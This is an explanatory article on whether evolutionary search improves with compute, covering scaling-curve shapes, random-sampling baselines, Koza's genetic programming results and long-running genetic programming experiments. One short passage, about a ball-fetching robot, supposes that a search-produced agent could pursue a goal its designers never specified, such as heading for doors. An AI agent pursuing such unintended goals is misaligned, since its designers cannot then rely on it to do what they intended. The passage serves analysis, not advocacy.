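# Does evolutionary search keep improving with compute, and what would that mean for AI built by search?

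## How evolutionary search works and how to tell whether it has stopped improving

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that find designs by trial and selection. A program holds a set of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them, tests the copies, and keeps some of the tested candidates as parents for the next round. The candidates may be timetables, machine parts, computer programs or the numerical settings of a neural network. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed one branch for engineering problems in the 1960s and 1970s, and John Holland introduced another in the 1970s. Engineers use these methods mainly when nobody can derive a good answer but a computer can score an attempt. More recently, researchers have used language models to write the alterations.

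Users of evolutionary search supply little more than a way to make candidates and a way to score them, so the obvious way to get better results is to run the search for longer or on more machines. If results keep improving with compute, then enough compute might produce highly capable agents (programs that choose actions) whose inner workings no one designed.

### The loop, run by hand

In a simple example, each candidate is a string of six bits, and its score is the number of ones. The rule that scores a candidate is the fitness function, and the program or test that applies it is the evaluator. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) describes a standard version of the search. The algorithm picks a parent at random, copies it, and flips each bit of the copy with a small probability. It repeats this until it has enough offspring, then ranks parents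 and offspring together and keeps the best. With two parents, two offspring, a flip probability of 1/6, and ties going to the offspring, three rounds might go as follows.

| Generation | Parents (score) | Offspring (score) | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010010 (2), 100110 (3) | 101110 (4), 010000 (1) | 101110, 100110 |
| 2 | 101110 (4), 100110 (3) | 110110 (4), 101110 (4) | 110110, 101110 |
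| 3 | 110110 (4), 101110 (4) | 111110 (5), 001111 (4) | 111110, 001111 |

Six new evaluations have raised the best score from 3 to 5. The last point will probably take longer, because a copy of 111110 becomes 111111 only if its final bit flips and the other five don't, which happens about one time in fifteen. At the start, when the best string had three zeros, a copy had about one chance in five of gaining a single 1. As a candidate gets better, fewer of the possible changes to it are improvements, so the slowdown doesn't indicate a fault in the search.

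Evolutionary algorithms differ in how they represent candidates and which ones they keep. A genetic algorithm works on strings or vectors, and usually recombines two parents as well as mutating candidates. For example, cutting the two parents of generation 3 after the second bit and joining the first parent's 11 to the second's 1110 gives 111110 without any mutation. Genetic programming applies the same operations to computer programs, swapping or rewriting pieces of code, so a candidate's length and structure can change during a run. Quality-diversity search groups candidates by how they behave and keeps the best of each group, so a slow crawling robot can survive alongside a fast hopping one.

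An evolution strategy perturbs a vector of numbers at random many times, then moves the vector towards the perturbations that scored well. Suppose the vector is a single number, now at 0, and that trials at +1 and −1 score 3 and 1. The average of the perturbations, each multiplied by its score, is (3 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 2 = 1, so the number moves up. *The Basics*, the introductory chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen (2025), derives this rule as an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the expected score rises fastest. An evolution strategy therefore trains a neural network in much the same way as ordinary gradient training, but with a noisier estimate of the gradient.

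### Two senses of "keeps improving"

"Keep improving" can mean that a search's score on a fixed objective keeps rising as its evaluation budget grows. That budget is the number of candidates the search may test or the compute it may spend on them. The phrase can also mean that the search keeps producing results that are new, or more complex than before, with no final target. Researchers call a search designed to do this "open-ended".

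Progress on an objective and open-endedness can each occur without the other. A search that has reached 111111 has stopped improving because it already has the best possible score on its objective. A simulated world might keep producing unfamiliar creatures for years without any of them getting better at a task that someone cares about. Open-endedness is also harder to measure, because someone must first define novelty or complexity, and the result can change with the definition.

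In both senses, the representation, which is the form in which candidates are written, limits what a search can find. A search over six-bit strings, for example, has only 64 possible candidates, however much compute it uses. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) gives a modern example, from searches in which a language model writes programs to improve mathematical bounds. Changing the search space raised the best performance a search could reach, and both simple and elaborate methods then found the better bounds. A search can therefore plateau because of its representation, in which case a better search procedure will not improve the results.

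### Three shapes of curve

When researchers plot the best score against the budget, the results tend to suggest one of a few shapes. The score may climb and then hit a hard ceiling. It may grow logarithmically, so that every doubling of the budget adds the same number of points; such a curve has no ceiling, but the price of each further point rises by a constant factor. Or it may follow a saturating power law:

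Q(b) = Qmax − A(b + b0)^(−a)

Here b is the budget and Q(b) is the quality reached with it. Qmax is the limit that the curve approaches but never reaches, A scales the remaining gap, a sets how quickly that gap shrinks, and b0 shifts the starting point. *From Search to Research* (Deng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes this form for language-model agents that repeatedly revise a formula for ranking stocks.

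With a = 0.5 and b0 = 0, the remaining gap is A divided by the square root of b, so quadrupling the budget halves the gap. The table compares this curve, using Qmax = 100 and A = 40, with a curve that has a hard ceiling at 80 and a logarithmic curve that gains 20 points each time the budget quadruples.

| Budget | Hard ceiling | Saturating power law | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
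| 4 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 16 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 64 | 80 | 95 | 120 |
| 256 | 80 | 97.5 | 140 |

All three have the same values in the first two rows, so an observer who stopped at a budget of 4 could not tell a search that is finished from one that will more than double its starting score.

If the exponent is a, halving the gap multiplies the required budget by 2^(1/a), which is 2 for a = 1, 16 for a = 0.25 and 1,024 for a = 0.1. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows this for neural network training, where the same kind of curve describes prediction error. When a is as low as 0.1, a search that is formally still improving has stopped for any practical purpose. Zhao and Ren also caution that a fitted exponent describes only the range over which it was measured, and that forecasts become less certain farther from that range. Both cautions apply to evolutionary search too.

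Data from Deng and colleagues show how hard it is to tell from a short run whether a search has stopped improving. They gave nine language models 50 tasks each and recorded an overall score after three, six and ten rounds of revision. Claude Opus 5 gained 12.2 points between the third and sixth rounds but only 4.8 between the sixth and tenth, which looks like saturation. MiniMax-M3 showed no such slowdown, gaining 7.9 points and then 10.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 13.9 to 33.5 and then stayed flat. But the budget grew by a factor of only 3.3 from the first measurement to the last, and over that range a power law with a = 0.5 and b0 = 0 would close less than half the remaining gap.

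Their scores also came largely from market data that the agents had no access to during the search. This is a stricter test than the search's own score, because quality on unseen data can drop while that score is still rising. If a search always keeps its best candidate and its evaluator is free of noise, its own score can never fall.

### The baseline: the best of n independent samples

A rising curve is weak evidence that selection is doing anything, because the curve also rises without any inheritance from one candidate to the next. If a procedure draws n candidates independently and keeps the best, the best score can rise as n grows but can never fall. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 draws lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of 1,000,000 about 4.9. The second hundredfold increase in draws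 therefore raises the best score less than the first. The chance that a single draw lands more than z standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so the number of draws needed to reach z grows roughly as e^(z²/2). This means z grows only about as fast as the square root of ln n, which is slower than a logarithm.

An evolutionary search must beat this curve at the same budget to show that its evolutionary part helps. This is hard when a language model generates the candidates, because independent samples are already good. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* compared purpose-built evolutionary systems with two simple baselines: independent sampling, and a procedure that prompts the model for new programs after showing it some earlier ones that ran successfully. In every setting, at least one baseline matched or exceeded the purpose-built system under the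 same budget. This result is weaker than it may sound, because the second baseline also passes information from one round to the next, and counting the better of two baselines slightly favours them.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how widely the finding applies. The simple baselines did worse on the three domains it examined. It also argues that they do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on any domain in the original comparison. Both systems use a language model to evolve programs.

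Independent sampling and evolution are two ends of one scale. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) fixes the budget N at 200 and splits it among k separate evolutionary runs of N/k generations each, so a single run is pure evolution and 200 runs of one generation each are pure sampling. On the hardest numerical task, where small rounding errors can ruin the answer, the evolutionary settings performed about equally well, with k = 1 and k = 10 the best. Deng and colleagues found a clearer difference, with five independent searches of two rounds each beating one search of ten rounds for all three models they tried. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the scores were 89.8 and 83.4. A long run that has stopped improving may have exhausted only what it could reach from its starting point, and fresh starts can test this with little compute.

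### A guarantee without a deadline

Günter Rudolph proved in 1994 that a genetic algorithm will, with probability one, eventually find the best possible candidate and keep it if two conditions hold, as Foxabbott recounts in *Diversity Is All You Need (To Converge)*. The algorithm must always keep the best candidate found so far, which is called elitism, and mutation must be able to turn any candidate into any other. Without elitism, the standard algorithm still finds the optimum repeatedly but loses it each time.

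Lehre and Oliveto give a short argument for bit strings. Suppose mutation flips each of n bits with probability 1/n. In the worst case, every bit is wrong and all n must flip at once, which has probability 1/n^n. Each step therefore has at least that chance of finding the optimum, whatever the current string. The chance of still missing it after t steps is at most (1 − 1/n^n)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows.

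For n = 100, however, the argument guarantees only that the average wait is at most 100^100, or 10^200, steps. There are only 2^100 strings of that length, about 1.3 × 10^30, so checking every one would give a far better guarantee. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) describes the search in such a proof as exhaustive in the limit, and *Statistical and Computational Tradeoff in Genetic Algorithm-Based Estimation* (2017) notes that Rudolph's theorem gives no information about the rate of convergence. Some problems do take about as long as the bound allows. Lehre and Oliveto point to a trap function on which the simplest algorithm needs on the order of n^n steps. The function rewards zeros everywhere except at the all-ones string, so selection leads to the all-zeros string, from which every bit must flip to reach the optimum.

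The speed of evolutionary search depends on how much guidance the score gives before the search reaches the optimum. Two functions on a string of n = 100 bits show this when the same algorithm runs on both. The algorithm holds one string, flips each bit of a copy with probability 1/n, and accepts the copy if it scores at least as well. The first function, OneMax, counts the ones. If k zeros remain, a copy gains a one with probability of at least k/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the average wait is at most en/k evaluations. Summing the waits from k = n down to k = 1 gives an upper bound of en(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which grows as e n ln n. For n = 100, that leading term is about 1,250. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (Hwang and Witt, 2019) gives a formula that includes the smaller terms, which lowers the estimate to about 1,070.

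Random sampling does not do this. A random 100-bit string has 50 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the best of a million independent draws has about 74 ones.

The second function, Needle, gives a score of one to the all-ones string and zero to everything else, so selection can't guide the search towards the solution. Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, derive the exact expected time, which is about 1.58 × 2^n evaluations for large n, or 2 × 10^30 here. At a billion evaluations a second, that would take about 60 trillion years. Independent guessing would need 2^n evaluations on average. Evolution is slower by a factor of 1.58 because more than a third of its mutations flip no bits and test the same string again. The algorithm and both functions satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorem.

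A search can also fail because of its settings. Foxabbott ran the same elitist algorithm three times, with a population of 30, on a rippled surface full of shallow dips, changing only the strength of selection and the size of the mutations. The guarantee covered all three runs. With strong selection and small mutations, the population collapsed within a handful of generations into a dip that was not the deepest. With weak selection and large mutations, it wandered without progress. With moderate selection and mutations that began large and then shrank, it reached the lowest point on the surface.

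A long plateau does not prove that a search is finished. The benchmark Jump scores strings by their number of ones, as OneMax does, except that strings just short of the optimum score badly. If that gap is three bits wide on a 100-bit string, the one-parent algorithm reaches 97 ones in fewer than 1,000 evaluations on average. It must then flip exactly the three remaining zeros in a single step, which takes about 2.6 million evaluations on average. The curve stays flat while the budget grows more than two thousandfold, and then jumps to the maximum. Foxabbott cites a proof by Dang, Friedrich and colleagues (2016) that a population which recombines parents, and is kept diverse, needs only on the order of n log n evaluations on the same kind of function. Unless the maximum is known, a flat curve can show at most that one search procedure has saturated over the range of budgets tried. The case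 for saturation is stronger if fresh starts, other operators and other representations all stop at the same level.

### The specified objective and the goals of the agent

Everything so far concerns the specified objective, which is what the designers wrote down for the search to maximise. Some searches produce agents, which, unlike bit strings, can have goals of their own, and a score curve can't show what those goals are. *The Basics* gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a ball, with a fitness function that measures how close it gets. Suppose that the ball lies beside the door in every trial. A controller that steers towards balls and one that steers towards doors will earn the same score, even a perfect one, so selection can't favour either. The fitness function is part of the search procedure and need not appear inside the controller. If the surviving controller heads for doors,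 reaching doors is an unspecified goal, an outcome that the agent pursues although no designer wrote it down. Whether stronger search makes such goals likely is a separate question from whether search keeps improving.

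## Koza's genetic programming on five generations of computers

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, made the best-known claim that genetic programming gets better results as computers get faster. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results that he considered competitive with human work, in fields from antenna design to software repair. Koza also argued that his group's results had become more substantial with each of five increases in computing power.

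### Growing a circuit from a single wire

Much of the group's work concerned analog electrical circuits. Each candidate in these searches is a program that builds a circuit from a simple "embryo", which often contains only one modifiable wire. Some instructions insert a transistor, capacitor, resistor or inductor. Others divide a wire into series or parallel branches, or connect distant points. A circuit simulator serves as the evaluator, using a netlist, a table of the finished circuit's components and their connections, to work out how the circuit would behave. Selection favours the programs whose circuits come closest to the specification.

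The goal of one run was to design a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the random first generation had a single capacitor from the signal line to ground. The capacitor filtered the signal somewhat, so the circuit scored better than those that did nothing useful. The best circuit of the run was a ladder with seven rungs, each consisting of a capacitor to ground and an inductor in the signal line. It met the specification and infringed George Campbell's 1917 patent.

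Koza also found that the best early candidates for lens systems and controllers had one or a few working parts. A random circuit with many parts almost never works, because the parts must be connected correctly and have values that suit one another. The search can add parts gradually only if the fitness measure gives some credit to partial designs.

### What counted as a human-competitive result

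Koza called a result human-competitive if it met any one of eight criteria:

- A: it matches a past patented invention, improves on one, or would itself qualify for a patent today.
- B: it equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new.
- C: it equals or beats an entry in an archive that an internationally recognised panel of experts maintains.
- D: it merits publication as a new scientific result, whatever its origin.
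- E: it equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made successive improvements.
- F: it equals or beats something that counted as an achievement in its field at the time of its discovery.
- G: it solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- H: it wins, or holds its own in, a regulated competition against people or programs that people wrote.

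These criteria cover a wide range of difficulty. The filter that reproduced a 1917 patent counts as one result, and so does a football-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup, a robot football competition.

### The five machines

Koza's group produced 28 human-competitive results between 1987 and 2002, and Koza assigned each to one of five computer systems. A petacycle is 10^15 processor cycles.

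| System | Period | Petacycles per day | Speed relative to the LISP machine | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 1 | 0 |
| Transtech, 64 nodes | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 9 | 2 |
| Parsytec, 64 nodes | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 204 | 12 |
| Alpha, 70 nodes | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 1,481 | 2 |
| Pentium II, 1,000 nodes | 2000–2002 | 30.0 | 13,900 | 12 |

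In 2002 the group gained roughly another factor of ten in computing power by running the Pentium machine for 28.8 days, against an average of 3.4 days for the group's typical runs. The run produced two inventions that received a US patent in 2005. One was a better set of rules for tuning PID controllers, which correct an error according to its present size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The other was a set of controllers with different designs that outperformed PID controllers tuned by two standard methods. Koza put the whole increase in computing power at 130,660-fold, but this is only approximate, since 28.8 divided by 3.4 is 8.5, which would give about 118,000.

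Koza matched this increase to the group's results, which progressed from toy problems to human-competitive results unrelated to patents, then to inventions patented in the twentieth century, inventions patented in the twenty-first, and finally new patentable inventions. He concluded that genetic programming can take advantage of exponentially growing computing power.

### How much of the progress came from compute

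Faster hardware clearly made some of this work feasible. Koza reports that the runs that reproduced six circuit patents from 2000 and 2001 took 80 hours, or about 100 petacycles. At the LISP machine's speed, that many cycles would have taken about 127 years. But he doesn't report how good the circuits would have been with a tenth of the compute or ten times as much, so we can't tell from his results how quality changes with compute.

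The counts don't supply one either. The Alpha was seven times as fast as the Parsytec but produced only 2 results, compared with the Parsytec's 12. The Pentium machine was 68 times as fast as the Parsytec and also produced 12, though in a shorter period. The counts also depend on how many problems the group attempted and how long it kept each machine.

Koza's progression from toy problems to patents is a qualitative ranking, and part of it is due to the dates of the machines and patents. No one could have reproduced a 2001 patent on a machine retired in 1997, however easy the circuit was. A later patent is also not necessarily harder to match than an earlier one.

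The group also chose new problems for each machine and improved its methods over time. It first published circuits grown from an embryo in 1996, two years after the LISP machine's period ended, so that machine's speed alone can't explain why it produced no human-competitive results. On later machines, the group extended the method to the physical layout of circuits and to general solutions that cover a family of specifications. To isolate the effect of compute, the group would have had to run the same method on the same problems with several different amounts of compute, repeating each run to average out luck.

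Koza called the relation a broad correlation and said precise comparisons are difficult because research groups use different processors, operating systems, networks and versions of the algorithm, and a processor cycle does more work on some machines than on others. For most of the 76 results, most of the computer time also went to the simulator, whose running time depends on the problem. Comparing results from a single group removes some of these differences, but the machines, simulators and methods still varied.

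### Measuring the cost as problems get harder

Mike Stimpson tried to measure scaling more directly in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011). He started by observing that people had evolved sorting programs, but nobody had evolved an operating system, a database or an air-traffic control system. He then varied the difficulty of small problems and recorded the median number of generations needed to evolve a working program.

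His first problem was sorting a list of integers. In a high-level language with one instruction for loops and another that compares and swaps two numbers, a standard sorting method takes three statements. In a low-level language of six simpler instructions, the same method takes 12. With two variables available, the search took 144 times as many generations in the low-level language, although the program was only four times as long.

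Stimpson also generated random programs to estimate the density D, the fraction of all possible programs that work. As he added variables, the number of generations grew slightly faster than 1/√D. Roughly the same relation held in one version of a second problem, computing the parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an odd or even number of ones). In both problems, working programs became rarer as the difficulty rose, and evolution took longer to find one.

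His figures also allow a comparison between evolution and random sampling. Each generation tested 20 programs, so the number of programs evolution tested is 20 times the number of generations. Random sampling has a 50% chance of success after about 0.69/D tests.

| Language and variables | Working programs | Median tests, evolution | Median tests, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level, 2 | 1 in 760 | 4,800 | 530 |
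| High-level, 10 | 1 in 43,000 | 53,000 | 30,000 |
| High-level, 20 | 1 in 474,000 | 212,000 | 329,000 |
| Low-level, 2 | 1 in 31 million | 699,000 | 21 million |

On the easiest problems, evolution was slower than random sampling. Its advantage appeared only when working programs were rare, and reached a factor of about 30 in the hardest case shown. The point at which evolution overtakes random sampling depends on the settings. With 80 programs per generation instead of 20, the easiest case took about 1,440 tests, still more than random sampling needs. Relative to how common working programs were, evolution did worse in a language of intermediate level than in either of the others. Stimpson suspected that the language's compare-and-swap instruction led evolution to favor mutations that destroyed useful loops.

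Even if an advantage of this kind grows without limit, the search can still become impractical. Stimpson used a hypothetical language with ten possible statements to illustrate this, assuming that the number of working programs is the square root of the number of possible ones. A problem that needs 20 statements then takes on the order of 10^5 generations, one that needs 40 takes 10^10, and one that needs 80 takes 10^20. One that needs 160 takes 10^40, which no hardware could run, though a competent programmer might write 160 statements in a day or two.

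Under these assumptions, the length of program that evolution can find grows with the logarithm of compute, and each tenfold increase adds four statements. The 130,660-fold increase that Koza described would add about 20. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the square-root assumption came from one small sorting problem and Stimpson's sorting programs had at most 30 statements. Even in his experiments, the density of working programs didn't fully predict how long evolution took. When he lengthened the programs while keeping the task fixed, working programs became more common, but beyond a certain length evolution generally took longer.

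The shape of the fitness function also mattered. When candidates were lists of n numbers and the score rose smoothly towards a single peak, evolution coped well with extra dimensions, and the number of generations needed grew roughly as n ln n. But in a problem with only 49 candidates, two of them correct, about a third of the runs got stuck. Stimpson stopped one after 100 million generations. These runs could reach a correct answer only by changing two numbers at once, but mutation changed one at a time, and changing either number alone lowered the score.

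These findings help explain why Koza's group succeeded with circuits while operating systems stayed out of reach. One instruction in a circuit-building program inserts a whole component, so a useful design needs few instructions. Even a filter with one capacitor earns a partial score in simulation. Stimpson likewise recommended using the most powerful statements available. He concluded that genetic programming suits small problems that people don't yet know how to solve.

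### The forecast and the awards since

Koza ended his review by forecasting that if computing power kept doubling every 18 months, an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes after ten years and less than a minute after twenty. He expected human-competitive results to become more frequent, more intricate and more impressive.

Koza's own list gives only weak support for the idea that results came faster over time. It has 25 entries from 1995–1999, 21 from 2000–2004 and 31 from 2005–2009, while computing power would have risen about tenfold from each period to the next at the rate he assumed. Of the last 31 entries, 16 are from 2005 alone, and six of those 16 are lens systems that his group reported together.

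The annual Human-Competitive Awards, known as the Humies, record later results. They began in 2004 at the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference (GECCO) and, according to *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present*, accept results from any form of evolutionary computation. The first year showed that the count of human-competitive results depends on judgement. Koza's 76 results include an image-texture program by Brian Lam and image filters by Lukas Sekanina, both of which won merit prizes in 2004, but the Humies list for that year labels both prizes "Not Human-Competitive".

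Recent prizes have gone to varied and often practical work. GECCO's *Humies Awards* (2024) lists a gold award for explainable algorithms that segment biomedical images and a silver for coin art. Erik Goodman, one of the judges, described the 2025 competition in SIGEvolution's *Volume 18, Issue 3* (2025). The gold went to RHEA, which converted 169 pandemic-policy models from expert teams into neural networks and recombined them. The silver went to LLaMEA, in which a language model writes and mutates optimisation algorithms. Two bronzes went to a method for focusing the current in cochlear implants and a search for drug co-crystals that form better tablets.

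Seven of the 15 entries on the 2025 Humies list named classic genetic programming among their methods, but only one of the four prize-winners did. That winner, the co-crystal search, also relied on deep generative models. The 2026 list has nine entries and six finalists. One finalist evolved circuits for Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, and another combined genetic programming with evolution strategies to find better ways of computing mathematical functions. A third, ShinkaEvolve, uses a language model to generate mutations. Some of the newer results therefore draw on the compute used to train language models, which Koza did not consider in his forecast.

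The Humies' organisers tightened the rules in 2026, so the fall from 15 entries to nine doesn't show that the field is producing less. The *Call For Entries* now lists four criteria instead of eight. A result must qualify as a patentable new invention, appear in a peer-reviewed journal as a new scientific result, beat the latest human solution to a hard problem, or win a regulated competition. Reproducing an old patent no longer counts. Of the 31 patent-related results on Koza's list, 29 duplicated or infringed an existing patent, and two were new inventions that he considered patentable.

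The awards show that evolutionary search has kept producing competitive results, but they can't show whether such results have become more frequent, since the judges give only a few prizes each year. They also can't link the results to compute, because the eleven items of information that entrants must supply don't include the number of evaluations used. Better evidence comes from running the search for longer on a fixed problem, as later researchers did for up to a million generations.

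## Genetic programming run for up to a million generations

Researchers usually stop a genetic programming run after about a hundred generations. William Langdon of University College London and Wolfgang Banzhaf of Michigan State University have continued some runs for up to a million. Each run keeps the same problem and method throughout, unlike Koza's comparison of five machines. Another researcher, Nic McPhee, had already found that his results from the first 100 generations could not safely be extrapolated to 3,000. Langdon and Banzhaf modeled their work on a laboratory experiment on bacteria.

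### Lenski's bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day a researcher moves one hundredth of each culture into a flask of fresh medium, where about 5 million cells grow to about 500 million before the glucose runs out (Baake, González Casanova and colleagues, 2018, *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment*). That adds roughly 6.6 doublings, or generations, a day. The team freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. The experiment moved to the University of Texas at Austin in 2022 and has since returned (Michigan State University, 2025). It restarted on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations (LTEE, *Return of the coli*).

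To measure fitness, researchers grow evolved and ancestral bacteria together in one flask and divide the growth of the first, counted in doublings, by that of the second. A fitness of 1.7 means that the evolved bacteria double 1.7 times for each doubling of their ancestors. Lenski's group fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, where w is mean fitness and t is the number of generations:

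Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007 t / (t + 4431)

Power law: w = (1 + 0.00515 t)^0.0950

The hyperbola approaches a maximum fitness of about 1.70, while the power law rises without limit, though its growth slows. Once t is large, each doubling of t multiplies fitness under the power law by only about 1.07.

In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) compared both curves with new measurements up to generation 60,000. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, mean fitness rose by 5.1%, whereas the power law predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%. Over the last 10,000 generations, which were not in the data used to fit the curves, fitness rose by 2.7%, whereas the power law predicted 1.7% and the hyperbola 0.5%.

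These results are strong evidence against a ceiling at 1.70, but they can't rule out a higher one. Even if the power law continues to hold, fitness will rise slowly, reaching 2 after about 286,000 generations, or about 120 years of daily transfers, and 3 after about 20 million generations.

Progress slows mainly because a beneficial mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fit. Baake and colleagues traced part of the slowdown to the experiment's design. Fitter bacteria use up the glucose sooner, which shortens the daily growth period and leaves less time for an advantage to take effect. In their model, this effect is too weak to explain all of the slowdown.

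Fitness here is also relative to a competitor. According to *The stagnation paradox*, a fitter strain need not grow faster than its ancestor when the two are grown separately, and evolved populations grown alone yield fewer cells. The fitness trend can also depend on the time unit. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) constructed a hypothetical case in which fitness per daily cycle levels off while fitness per generation keeps rising. But when they reanalysed the competition data from Lenski's experiment, both measures showed the same long-term trend.

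### A Boolean target with only 65 possible scores

Langdon studied the same question with evolving computer programs in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017). The target was the six-input multiplexer, a Boolean function in which two inputs select which of the other four becomes the output. A program's fitness was the number of the 64 possible input combinations for which it gave the correct output.

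Each program was a tree. Its leaves were the inputs, the nodes above them combined values with AND, OR, NAND or NOR, and the root node at the top gave the answer. All variation came from crossover, which replaces a randomly chosen branch of one parent with a branch from another. To choose each parent, the algorithm drew seven programs at random and took the best.

In a typical run with a population of 500, generation 312 was the first in which every program had full marks, so no later program could score higher. About a third of the later generations again had only perfect programs, and most of the others contained a few that crossover had just damaged. The run continued until generation 5,355, when a tree reached the limit of a million nodes.

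With 64 test cases there are only 65 possible scores, so the best score can rise at most 64 times. With a smaller population of 50 programs, only two of ten runs of up to 100,000 generations found a program that passed all 64 tests.

### A polynomial, and then a chaotic series

*Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) switched to a target with continuous values to remove that limit on the number of improvements. The programs had to approximate the polynomial x^6 − 2x^4 + x^2 for x between −1 and 1, using x, 250 constants and the four arithmetic operations. Fitness was the mean absolute error at 48 fixed points, so improvements could be as small as the precision of the arithmetic allowed.

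| Population | Runs | Generations reached | Improvements per run | Runs within 0.01 at all 48 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | under 10,000 | 389 to 3,583 | 9 |
| 500 | 6 | 23,937 to 111,582 | 664 to 5,852 | 3 |
| 48 | 11 | 143,251 to 1,000,000 | 3 to 2,921 | 0 |

Seven of the ten runs with the largest population produced more than 1,000 improvements, meaning programs better than any earlier one in the same run. The improvements got smaller over time. In the longest run with a population of 500 programs, the last improvement came only 2,819 generations before the end. Langdon and Banzhaf saw no hint in the larger populations that progress was about to stop.

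The million-generation runs are much weaker evidence for continued improvement. Only four runs lasted that long, each with a population of 48 programs, and they made 11, 7, 8 and 3 improvements. In one of them, the best program from generation 19 onwards returned 0.0769947 whatever the input. Its mean error was 0.046, on a target polynomial that varies only between 0 and about 0.148. The population had contained programs that came close to the polynomial at more points, but their average error was higher than the constant's, so they died out.

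The runs with 4,000 programs got much better results than the runs with 48, even though they tested fewer programs and their programs weren't larger. Each of the larger populations tested fewer than 40 million programs, whereas a population of 48 tests 48 million in a million generations. The largest programs in the runs with 4,000 had 13 to 15 million nodes, compared with 50 to 397 million in ten of the eleven runs with 48. Small populations didn't always get stuck. One made 2,921 improvements, the last in generation 752,071, in a program of 13 million nodes.

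Langdon and Banzhaf later extended the experiment to programs of more than two billion instructions. In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (2022), they again reported continued innovation but concluded that the programs' depth limited it.

Langdon's book chapter *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (2026) reports the most recent experiment. The task was to predict the Mackey-Glass series, a chaotic sequence of numbers, here rounded to discrete values. The programs were lists of instructions that operate on registers (small stores for numbers), and both crossover and mutation altered them. The runs reached 100,000 generations and programs of 4 million instructions, and typically found hundreds of improvements in their later stages. An earlier poster on the same task is titled *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming*, but the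 target was fixed, so these improvements are progress on an objective.

### Bloat

A short program can compute the polynomial exactly, because x^6 − 2x^4 + x^2 equals (x − x^3)^2. Written as a tree with only subtraction and multiplication, that formula has 15 nodes. In each of the ten runs with 4,000 programs, the largest tree had more than 13 million nodes.

Researchers call this growth bloat because programs get longer without a matching gain in what they do. It can happen in a Boolean program when one input to an AND node is always 0. The node's output is then always 0, so the branch that supplies the other input can't affect it. Crossover can rewrite that branch completely, and the child will still behave exactly as its parent did. The larger such inactive branches are, the more likely crossover is to land in one and do no harm.

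Langdon found that in generation 400 of a typical Boolean run, one perfect tree had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 affected its output. A crossover point chosen at random in that tree would hit one of those 111 about 0.7% of the time. The code that affected the output lay around the root and changed little over thousands of generations.

Selection then favours large trees even when every parent has a perfect score. In the same run, 90% of the children that scored worse than their perfect parents had inherited their root from a tree of below-average size. Selection removed these children, so the average size slowly rose.

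This pressure fades once damage becomes so rare that every program in a generation has the same score. Tree sizes then drift up and down at random. Langdon estimated that this drift would begin near a tree size equal to the population size times the number of active instructions, which is about 250,000 nodes for populations of 500 and 25,000 for populations of 50. The median over the ten long runs was about 42,500 nodes, which roughly agrees, at best, with the estimate for populations of 50.

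Bloat also increases the compute needed for each generation as a run goes on. In the first polynomial run with 4,000 programs, average tree size grew roughly as the 1.2th power of the number of generations between generations 10 and 1,000. If the evaluator visits every node and growth continues at that rate, the total work grows as the 2.2th power. Doubling the number of generations then takes about 4.6 times as much compute, so fitness improves more slowly with compute than with generations. Size and memory limits, rather than a fitness plateau, ended all ten runs with 4,000 programs, all six with 500, and seven of the eleven with 48.

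### Why changes deep in a program disappear

Inactive branches are an extreme case of a more general effect. Suppose crossover changes a branch far below the root, so that it passes a different number to the node above it. That node combines the number with the value from its other branch. If the node multiplies and the other value is 0, the result is still 0. Every node between there and the root then receives the same value as before, and the program's answer on that test doesn't change.

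Multiplication by zero is the plainest example of an operation that loses information, but addition loses it too. Langdon (2022) points out in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* that 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so nobody can recover the original pair from the sum. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes in up to 64 bits of information and returns at most 32. In the Boolean programs, an input that is true in half the test cases carries one bit per case, but the AND of two such inputs is true in only a quarter of them and carries about 0.81 bits.

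Each operation on the way up is therefore another chance for the altered calculation to produce the same value as the original. Once the two values match on a test, they match all the way to the root. Langdon calls this failed disruption propagation.

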